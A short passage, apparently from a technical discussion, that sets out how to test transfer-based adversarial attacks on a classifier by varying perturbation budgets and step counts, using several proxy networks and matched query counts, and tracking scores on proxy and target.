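A test would have to vary the number of steps and the budget together, using several budgets between 0.005 and 0.05 and steps large enough to reach the limit of each budget. It would need at least three proxies for the same target: the target itself, a separately trained copy and a foreign network. Every version of the attack should check labels on the target with the same number of queries, because an attack that makes 100 checks can get closer to the boundary than one that makes 15, regardless of how useful its gradients are.

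The most useful measurement would be the score on both models after each step, recorded separately for right and wrong predictions. If the damage shrinks on both models, the search is the problem and smaller steps should help. If the damage keeps growing on the proxy while shrinking on the target, the attack is fitting the proxy, and more steps of the same kind would probably weaken its effect on the target further.
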